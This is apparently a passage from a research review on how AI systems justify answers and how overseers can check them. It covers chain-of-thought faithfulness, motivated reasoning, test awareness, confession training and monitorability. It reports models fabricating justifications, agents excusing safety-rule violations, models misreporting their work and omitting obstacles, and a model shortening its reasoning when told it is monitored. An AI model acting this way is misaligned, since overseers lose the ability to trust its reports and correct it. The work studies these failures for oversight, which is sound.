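*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested a situation closer to working for a client who wants a particular result. Models analysed data containing a known pattern, and some prompts pushed them towards a conclusion. The strongest models did best with neutral prompts but declined most under pressure. This is partly expected, because a model that already does badly has less room to decline. Even so, an organisation can't assume that a more capable model will be better at resisting pressure towards the result the organisation prefers.

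### Sticking to an earlier answer

Commitment is easier to study in models than in people, because an experimenter can remove a model's earlier answer from the prompt, leaving the model with no record of having given it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*.

Researchers asked models which of two numbers was the latitude of a given city. A second prompt then offered advice from another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no opinion. In half the conditions, the tested model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

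Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its initial answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. The difference was largest when the adviser disagreed, at 39.2 per cent with the answer visible and 85.0 per cent with it hidden.

The researchers also measured the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its first answer, and compared it with the probability that Bayes' rule would give. For example, suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The adviser has a 30 per cent chance of disagreeing if the model's answer is correct and a 70 per cent chance if it is wrong. The model's confidence should therefore fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 per cent.

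When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In the example, a fall of that size would leave the model about 37 per cent confident, so it would change its answer. Supporting advice moved its confidence by nearly the right amount (1.095 times). The table shows how far the model's confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

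| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

With no advice, seeing its own answer made the model much too confident, although this gave it no new information. When the adviser disagreed, the model overreacted to the criticism, but its bias toward the visible answer was stronger. These two errors largely cancelled out, so the model ended up only slightly overconfident.

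### Is this defensive bolstering?

Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for why models stick to their answers. On an easy task, models usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as the models' own, so they were not just copying text. Models also stuck to their answers when the prompt contained all the information they needed, so the effect did not depend on a visible answer outweighing the model's memory of facts.

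The most revealing test attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2 per cent) as when it was hidden (31.3 per cent). Sensible use of evidence would produce the reverse, because another model's answer is a second opinion and should carry more weight than a reminder of one's own.

This dependence on ownership resembles commitment in people, but the experiment does not show defensive bolstering. The models gave only a letter and a confidence score, which don't reveal whether they had focused on reasons for their first answer. The researchers also didn't vary whether the model expected to have to justify its answer. In the 1989 experiment, taking a stand simplified people's thinking only if they were accountable, whereas Gemma became more confident with no audience beyond the ordinary conversation.

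Kumaran and colleagues suggested that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. They compared this to findings in people, who may commit to a choice in order to keep their later judgments consistent. This explanation does not require people or models to be protecting an image.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more often to answers they could see. All of these models are now old, and the questions were narrow. Shapira and colleagues challenged models, including newer ones, that had first answered correctly. The newer models still followed false claims, especially from sources that appeared reliable, but the experiments did not compare visible answers with hidden ones.

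### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Many models write a chain of thought, a text that sets out intermediate reasoning, before they answer. An overseer can read it much as an auditor reads the council official's file, and has the same reason to doubt it, because the text may contain excellent reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons reflect what determined its answer.

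A common way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions using it. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers first have a model solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 71. They then present the same problem after a sentence saying that a friend said the answer was 69, which is close enough to look like an honest mistake. If the model now answers 69, the friend's remark probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the friend or presents 69 as the result of a calculation.

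Norton and colleagues exposed biased hiring decisions in a similar way, by comparing people's choices between different versions of the applications.

The results depend partly on what counts as an admission. *Beyond Accuracy* counted an admission only if one sentence contained both a word that flagged the influence and a reference to the hint's source or value. This rule excludes vague remarks, but it could miss an admission spread over two sentences.

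The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they showed that models could use a chain of thought to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues studied the same question in reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. As the title indicates, these models can also leave out what influenced their answers.

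Reasoning models seem to be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But the study used only one kind of hint, a suggestion from the user, on one set of exam questions. A model might learn to mention a user's suggestion and still omit other influences.

Planted hints are also artificial, so a model that fails on these trick questions might still be open about its reasons in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithfulness without planting hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. For example, it might answer "yes" to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" Reasoning models generally did better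 in this study too, but were still not entirely faithful.

Other researchers have edited the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. *Lie to Me* reports that faithfulness measured this way varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single percentage can't describe how faithful a model is in general.

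Asking a model to be fair does not seem to make its explanations more faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the actual influences on models' answers with those their explanations implied. Adding an instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes left Claude 3.5 Sonnet's faithfulness score almost unchanged (0.64 against 0.62). GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.61, but both estimates were very uncertain, so the fall may mean little.

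### Reasoning towards a trained conclusion

Reasoning can be faithful and still be biased, as when a hiring manager sincerely believes in criteria that happen to favour the candidate she wants. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish this motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness. A model's chain of thought could record its reasoning perfectly and still mislead an overseer if that reasoning was directed at a particular conclusion from the start.

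The researchers produced motivated reasoning in a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs so that they become more frequent. They trained the model in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and the others rewarded it for always recommending one kind of option, such as a larger payment later over a smaller one now. The researchers then gave each trained model a constitution, or list of principles, that required the opposite behavior.

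As training went on, the models followed the constitution less often and increasingly twisted its principles to justify what they had learned to do. One model reasoned that a racist essay would help combat racism by making people angry and so raising awareness.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). One of the researchers also scored 50 examples from one setting, and 46 of those scores were within one point of the model's. This gives some support to the model's scores, although an independent rater would have been better.

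The prompts may have encouraged motivated reasoning. In four of the five settings, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it thought the right response was before it went through the constitution, so the conclusion came first. When they simply told the models to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased with training, but less steadily.

The justifications could fool a weak reader. The researchers used the original Llama model to judge whether answers followed the constitution. In some cases, it correctly identified a violation when it saw only the answer, then approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The number of these cases grew with training. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the judge, the reasoning misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Mercier and Sperber expect listeners to be more demanding than speakers, but a listener must also be able to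 spot a bad argument.

Prior training has some of the same effects as prior commitment in people, because the model produces reasons for a conclusion it already favours. A preference learned in training is enough to explain Howe and Carroll's results. Howe and Carroll did not vary who would read the reasoning, so their results do not suggest that the models were protecting an image, as Fox and Staw's administrators seemed to be.

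*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found something similar in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Under pressure to complete a task, they used their reasoning to make sophisticated excuses for breaking safety rules. Greater reasoning ability could make the result worse, as with the accountable students who found meaning in irrelevant facts.

### Justifying an answer to an unknown reader

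If the social contingency model applied to language models, a model that expected to justify itself to a reader with unknown views would consider more objections before answering. A sound test of this prediction would have to vary what the prompt reveals about the reader and measure the quality of the reasoning, and no published study appears to have done both.

In the closest test, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion (*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*). In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law and rated their support for it. Some had to justify their opinion, others had to justify their party affiliation, and a third group had to justify neither. Having to justify their party affiliation made people agree more with their party, but having to justify their opinion did not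 change their views.

The models did not reproduce the human pattern across the four studies. No model's average ratings had a strong positive correlation with people's, although two models had moderate correlations in the energy study. The main experiment collected only numbers, so the researchers had no reasoning to score for integrative complexity. Some models wrote out reasons in a further test, but the researchers did not analyse them. People's average opinions barely moved in front of an unknown audience in 1989, so the absence of a shift in opinion is little evidence for or against this prediction.

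Many models avoided giving an opinion, and only three of the ten answered often enough in all four studies to be compared. In the energy study, the instruction to justify oneself made some models refuse more often and others less often. Claude 3 Haiku often failed to answer when it had to justify a party affiliation, whereas Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash often did so when they had nothing to justify. Ploger's accountable students also dropped out more often, so experiments on people or models need to count missing answers.

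Researchers could test the prediction by giving a model the same request for reasons in every condition and varying only the reader's stated politics (liberal, conservative or unspecified). If the request also varied, a model might write a longer and more balanced text just because the prompt asked for a justification. Half of the models could commit to an answer first, as half of the participants did in the 1989 study.

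However, an unspecified reader may not be unknown to a model, because training on many people's ratings has already taught it to produce what a typical reader likes. It may therefore be able to satisfy most readers without considering more objections.

### Being scored

People who must justify themselves usually also expect to be evaluated, but a prompt can mention an evaluation without asking for reasons. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such prompts in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. In their game, another participant reported the colour of a chip, and the model rated the report's reliability, with 1 meaning complete trust and 0.5 meaning that the report was worthless. Reports were truthful 80 per cent of the time, but the prompt did not include this information.

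Over twelve rounds without scoring, GPT-5.6 Luna at a low reasoning setting gave an average reliability of 0.81. When told it would be scored for accuracy, but never told whether a report was true, Luna put the reliability at 0.5 in nearly every session and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 5 and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra also dismissed most reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed fewer than it had without scoring, and Claude Opus 5 did not change.

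The scoring rule, 1 minus the squared error, helps explain why 0.5 is attractive. An estimate of 0.5 always scored 0.75, while an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.96 for a true report but only 0.36 for a false one. The 0.8 estimate had a better average, 0.84, but a model with no information about the participant could not determine this. Arnold and colleagues correctly counted the retreat to 0.5 as worse performance, but 0.5 was also easy to defend.

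When the game revealed the truth after each round, Luna's estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Luna needed this feedback, not just the expectation of a score, to learn how far to trust the reports.

In sessions without scoring, Sonnet dismissed 8 per cent of reports at a low reasoning setting and 23 per cent at a high one, so more reasoning did not solve the problem either. Even if an unknown audience makes models reason more, their judgments may not improve.

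### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because its prompt suggests that someone is watching. This differs from accountability because the observer doesn't have to ask for reasons or have a known opinion. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer to overseers than it is.

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. Depending on the condition, the prompt stated that researchers were monitoring the debate, that an automated system was monitoring it, that researchers were an audience but were not evaluating it, or that nobody was watching.

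The study measured vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, or 0.8. From the first round to the last, this ratio rose by 24 to 25 per cent with monitoring by people or an unnamed observer, by 22 per cent with automated monitoring and by 18 per cent with a passive audience. The overall difference between conditions was statistically significant (p = .031).

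Covas and Hidalgo Toledo concluded that the model responded more to human observers than to automated ones, but the difference was only two or three percentage points, with 20 debates in each condition. The overall test does not show that those particular conditions differed. The ratio of distinct words to total words also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur. The passive audience produced the longest messages, so some of the apparent effect on vocabulary may be an effect on length.

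Even if the result is reliable, it concerns style, and a model that uses more varied words under observation is not necessarily more honest or careful. The prompts also announced the monitoring, whereas a model in a real safety test might have to infer it from clues such as an oddly tidy scenario. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model can recognise an evaluation and whether it behaves differently when it does. The private-grader experiment by Shapira and colleagues suggests that whether a model behaves differently depends on the behaviour being tested, because information about who would see the answer hardly affected sycophancy.

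### Where the comparison breaks down

The hiring manager will meet her panel again, and a reputation for poor judgment could follow her for years. A language model normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, unless someone has saved notes and put them in the prompt. It has no reputation to protect between conversations, yet it may still agree with its user or stick to an answer. Developers can train later versions on past conversations, so a model's behaviour can have consequences whether or not it cares what anyone thinks.

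Nobody has shown that models feel pressure. A model might write that it feels nervous, as accountable people reported in 1989, but this would be weak evidence because the model learned to write from texts by people who had such feelings. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* acknowledges that its pressure consisted of textual cues, such as urgent wording, with no material consequences. Such experiments show that a model responds to the wording, but not whether anything in the model resembles stress.

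Finally, a model's chain of thought may not be the computation that decided its answer. The thoughts that people listed in 1989 were also an imperfect record, but researchers can test the connection more directly in a model. If a model wrote a more balanced chain of thought when facing an unknown audience, researchers could delete or reverse one of its objections, then let the model finish. If the answer never changed, the additional objections were probably there only for the reader.

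## How should an overseer ask an AI system for reasons?

Suppose the hiring manager oversees an AI system that ranks the applications. The research on people suggests that she should keep her own preference out of the question, ask for considerations before a verdict, and check the explanation against evidence that the system did not write. It also suggests that developers should choose deliberately between rewarding a model's reasoning steps and rewarding its results. Experiments on models give each proposal some support, but not always for the same reasons as in people.

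### Keeping the preferred answer out of the question

If the manager writes "I like Anna for this post, do you agree?", a sycophantic model may recommend Anna whatever the applications contain. Telling the model that somebody else will read the answer probably won't help, since it made little difference in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. The manager has to leave her opinion out of the prompt instead.

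She should still pass on what she knows, such as "Anna's last employer told me that she trained four new colleagues", because this is evidence about Anna that a good model should use. Leading questions are harder to avoid, because even "What are Anna's main strengths?" reveals an unstated preference. A system that keeps notes from earlier conversations may also have a record of whom she has favoured before.

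If she isn't sure whether she has influenced the answer, she can ask twice in separate conversations, saying in one that she prefers Anna and in the other that she prefers Ben. If the recommendation follows her stated preference, she should trust neither answer.

If an overseer hides her opinion, the model should be less likely to echo it, but there is no good evidence yet that hiding it makes a model think more carefully. It also can't remove preferences the model acquired in training.

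### Asking for considerations before a verdict

A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model writes "Anna" and then explains why, the explanation can't have influenced the choice, but considerations set out before the answer could influence it.

The experiments on commitment also support this, since Gemma was much more likely to keep an answer that it could see. Howe and Carroll's results hint that asking for a verdict first encourages motivated reasoning. A manager who wants a second opinion should therefore start a new conversation without the earlier verdict.

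But many current models write a chain of thought before they answer the user. Such a model may choose Anna in its chain of thought and then present a balanced list of considerations because the manager asked for the list first. Her request would then control only the order in which the model presents the considerations and its choice. She could ask for the considerations in one message and mention the decision only in the next, though a model that receives twelve job applications can easily guess that it will be asked to choose among them.

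A longer list of reasons isn't always better, as the accountable students showed when they read meaning into Robert's tennis playing. The manager could remove hobbies from the applications before the model sees them, then ask which facts would change the ranking if they were false. This precaution is based on research with people, and researchers have not tested whether models show the dilution effect more strongly when they have to list considerations.

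Written reasoning also costs money. In November 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on an OpenAI study in which models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra could increasingly solve hard problems without recording the intermediate steps in detail. OpenAI's researchers attributed this partly to the models' growing ability, and partly to their architecture, their training and the wish to save computation. Earlier OpenAI research had found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to check but needs more computation, which gets expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

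### One maths problem, scored two ways

Developers can reward a model for reaching the right result or for taking the right steps, much as supervisors can hold a forecaster accountable for outcomes or process. Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, which equals 1/4. The table shows how three solutions would score.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, leaving 1/4 | 1 | 0 of 1 steps correct |
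| Divides both numbers by 8 to get 2/8, then writes that 2/8 is 1/3 | 0 | 1 of 2 steps correct |
| Divides both numbers by 8 to get 2/8, then divides both by 2 to get 1/4 | 1 | 2 of 2 steps correct |

Crossing out digits is not a valid method, and it works here by luck. With 12/24 it would give 1/4 instead of 1/2. An outcome reward is the same for the lucky solution and the sound one, so it strengthens both. It also gives nothing to the second solution, which was on the right track until its last step.

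Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They found that rewarding results produced correct final answers with fewer human labels, but that getting sound reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or something that approximated it. They recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback in most other cases. A hiring decision would call for process feedback, because it can't be tested the way a programmer tests code by running it.

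Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process feedback on harder problems, taken from a collection of competition mathematics called MATH. They trained verifiers, models that estimate whether a solution is correct. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), outcome supervision rewarded a verifier for predicting whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed, while process supervision trained it to predict people's judgments of each step. The system with process supervision solved 78 per cent of a representative set of test problems, an improvement of about 8 per cent on outcome supervision.

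The improvement depended on 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. Lightman and colleagues reduced the amount of labeling needed with active learning, in which researchers choose the most useful solutions to label.

These results seem to conflict with the forecasting tournament, where people who answered for results did better, but the process measures were very different. Chang and colleagues rewarded diligence and well-explained forecasts, which usually go with accuracy but don't guarantee it. A step in a maths problem is either valid or not, and a solution made up entirely of valid steps must be right. Judging the step "five more years of experience outweigh twenty points on the test" is more like judging a forecaster's explanation, because labellers could only say whether it sounded reasonable.

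More recent systems apply the same idea after training. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about financial reports. A checker verifies the intermediate arithmetic and the sources of citations without access to the correct answer. People don't have to label every step, but the method only covers steps that a checker can verify mechanically. For example, a calculation can be correct and cite the right page but use the wrong year's profits.

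### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

Outcome rewards can also make explanations worse. In another part of their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that planted hints suggested. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, the models often made up false justifications for these answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints.

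Rewarding an AI system for reasoning that looks honest can make its stated reasoning less informative. OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, therefore advise developers to keep the chain of thought away from automated graders, the models that score outputs during reinforcement learning. (A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.) The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how developers use or release the finished model.

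Monitors, unlike graders, look for misconduct. OpenAI still lets monitors read the chain of thought, but tries to keep what they find there from affecting the model's reward. Similarly, in the 1989 experiment on policy opinions, participants listed their thoughts privately, and their partner did not see them.

Developers have sometimes broken this separation by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses showed no clear loss of useful information in the models' reasoning, though it could not rule out effects harder to measure. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Opus 4.6. These few accidents did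 no visible harm, but they are weak evidence that deliberate, sustained grading of the chain of thought would be safe.

A developer who keeps the chain of thought away from graders can't also reward its individual steps. One possible compromise is to grade the steps of a worked solution that the model writes as part of its answer. The overseer would then have both a graded solution and an ungraded chain of thought. The two could still differ, so the developer would need to watch for differences.

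### Paying for confessions

An overseer can also ask for a separate report and reward it only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking gave an answer and was then asked for a "confession". The model had to list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about.

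A separate reward model scored the confession, and this score never affected the reward for the answer. A model that had cheated on a task could therefore admit it without losing any reward. Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line that rewards culprits for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of the original offence.

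This arrangement would remove a major reason for defensive bolstering in people such as Fox and Staw's insecure administrators. The method can work on a confession-trained model even if the model fears nothing, because training makes rewarded reports more common.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. This figure seems to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions. On that reading, the model failed to confess about 9 per cent of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the tests, but 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth. An overseer therefore can't judge from the average alone how far to trust a report that everything went well.

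OpenAI also tested confessions with a weak grader. A weaker model scored both the answers and the confessions, so the model in training could exploit mistakes in either score. It learned to exploit the scoring of its answers, and the weak grader's scores for them rose while a stronger evaluator's fell. Over the same period its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a story the grader would accept.

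This result is encouraging, but the experiment was small, and OpenAI, which developed the method and reported the result, described it as a proof of concept. The model mostly failed to confess when the instructions were ambiguous or it had not noticed its mistake. Confession training rewards candour, which helps only with what the model can detect about its own behaviour. A model that ranks Anna first partly because of her name may be as unaware of this as a sincere but biased manager.

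### Checking explanations against other evidence

If the system claims to have read all twelve applications, the manager can check the log of files it opened. If it claims that Anna has ten years of experience, the manager can check Anna's application. She can also change a name and run the ranking again to see whether the result changes. This tests for an influence that the system's stated reasons may leave out.

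Recent models show why she should check. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. His *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A log of actions can expose both problems if the model can't edit it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommended keeping such logs in write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite.

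The chain of thought has also become a less dependable source of reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

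Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports results from more than 13,000 tasks that measured how well models can control their written reasoning. With chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. When researchers told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no written reasoning. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model will leave more to read when it thinks harder, as an accountable person usually does.

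These findings don't establish that Astra routinely hides its actions, because most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. Inc. Russia also reports that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is reassuring only if the flagging method worked equally well for both models, which is uncertain when one is harder to monitor.

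A convincing explanation can make checking worse. The UK's AI Security Institute asked one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to review records in which another, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules of a simulated security task. Exame reports that the reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought.

OpenAI's technical report on the test did not give the number of records or explain why the reviewer did worse. The explanations may have persuaded it, just as explanations persuaded Howe and Carroll's weak judge, or the length of the records may have distracted it. The two models also came from the same family and may have shared blind spots. In other experiments, Exame notes, reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they missed when they saw only actions. An overseer could get some of the benefit of each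 approach by having one reviewer judge the actions alone and another judge them together with the reasoning, then investigating any case that either one flags. This would produce more false alarms, so it suits decisions where a missed violation does much more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

### The overseer answers to someone too

The manager still has to explain her choice to the hiring panel. Long before anyone used language models, psychologists studied whether having to explain a choice makes people check a system more carefully.

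Automation bias is relying on an automated system's signals instead of carefully examining the evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the system despite better evidence that it is wrong. The manager makes an error of omission if she overlooks a strong applicant whom the system left off its list. She makes an error of commission if she interviews the system's top-ranked applicant even though his application shows that he lacks a required licence.

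Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the bias in a basic flight simulator with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students who relied only on their instruments responded to events far more reliably than students with the aid. The aid was meant to reduce mistakes, but students with it seem to have stopped checking the instruments.

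The same researchers then tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Because participants could see the correct readings throughout, this fits Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that accountability reduces biases caused by too little attention. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites the study as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research covers people who work with automation.

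The result did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots, like auditors, work under constant review, so one more request for an explanation may change little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did better, but the researchers found this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

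The panel's choice of question probably matters as well. If its members trust the system, the manager has a reason to conform to their view and follow the ranking without reading further, because "the system ranked this applicant first" is the easiest answer to give. If the panel asks her to name one applicant she thinks the system misjudged, she has to read the applications to find one. She might also invent a disagreement to satisfy the panel, so it should accept "none" when she can explain how she checked. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI systems.

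### Do explanations help people check?

An explanation could help the manager find the system's mistakes, or just make her trust the system more. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people work with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The person and system together were no more accurate with explanations than without them.

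Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found more favourable results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of checking it. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone, but helped little when reading them took as much work as solving the maze.

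This could explain the difference between the two papers. A highlighted route through a maze is easy to verify, because a person can see whether it crosses a wall. A well-written paragraph about why a review is positive, or why Anna would make a good colleague, gives the reader nothing definite to check. The manager should therefore ask for explanations that cite particular lines in the applications, and then read some of those lines.

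An overseer may also check an AI's suggestion better if she makes up her own mind first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that interrupt people's habit of accepting AI suggestions, for instance by having them decide before they see the suggestion. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants most disliked the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction might remove the most effective ones.

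Deciding first is also risky, because the manager could become committed to her choice and reject good advice from the system. The anonymous participants in the 1989 study took a stand without simplifying their thinking, which suggests that a private, provisional ranking would carry less of this risk than one she has already sent to the panel. These experiments used short tasks and systems much weaker than today's, so they can't show how a manager would behave after a year with a system that had been right nearly every time she checked.
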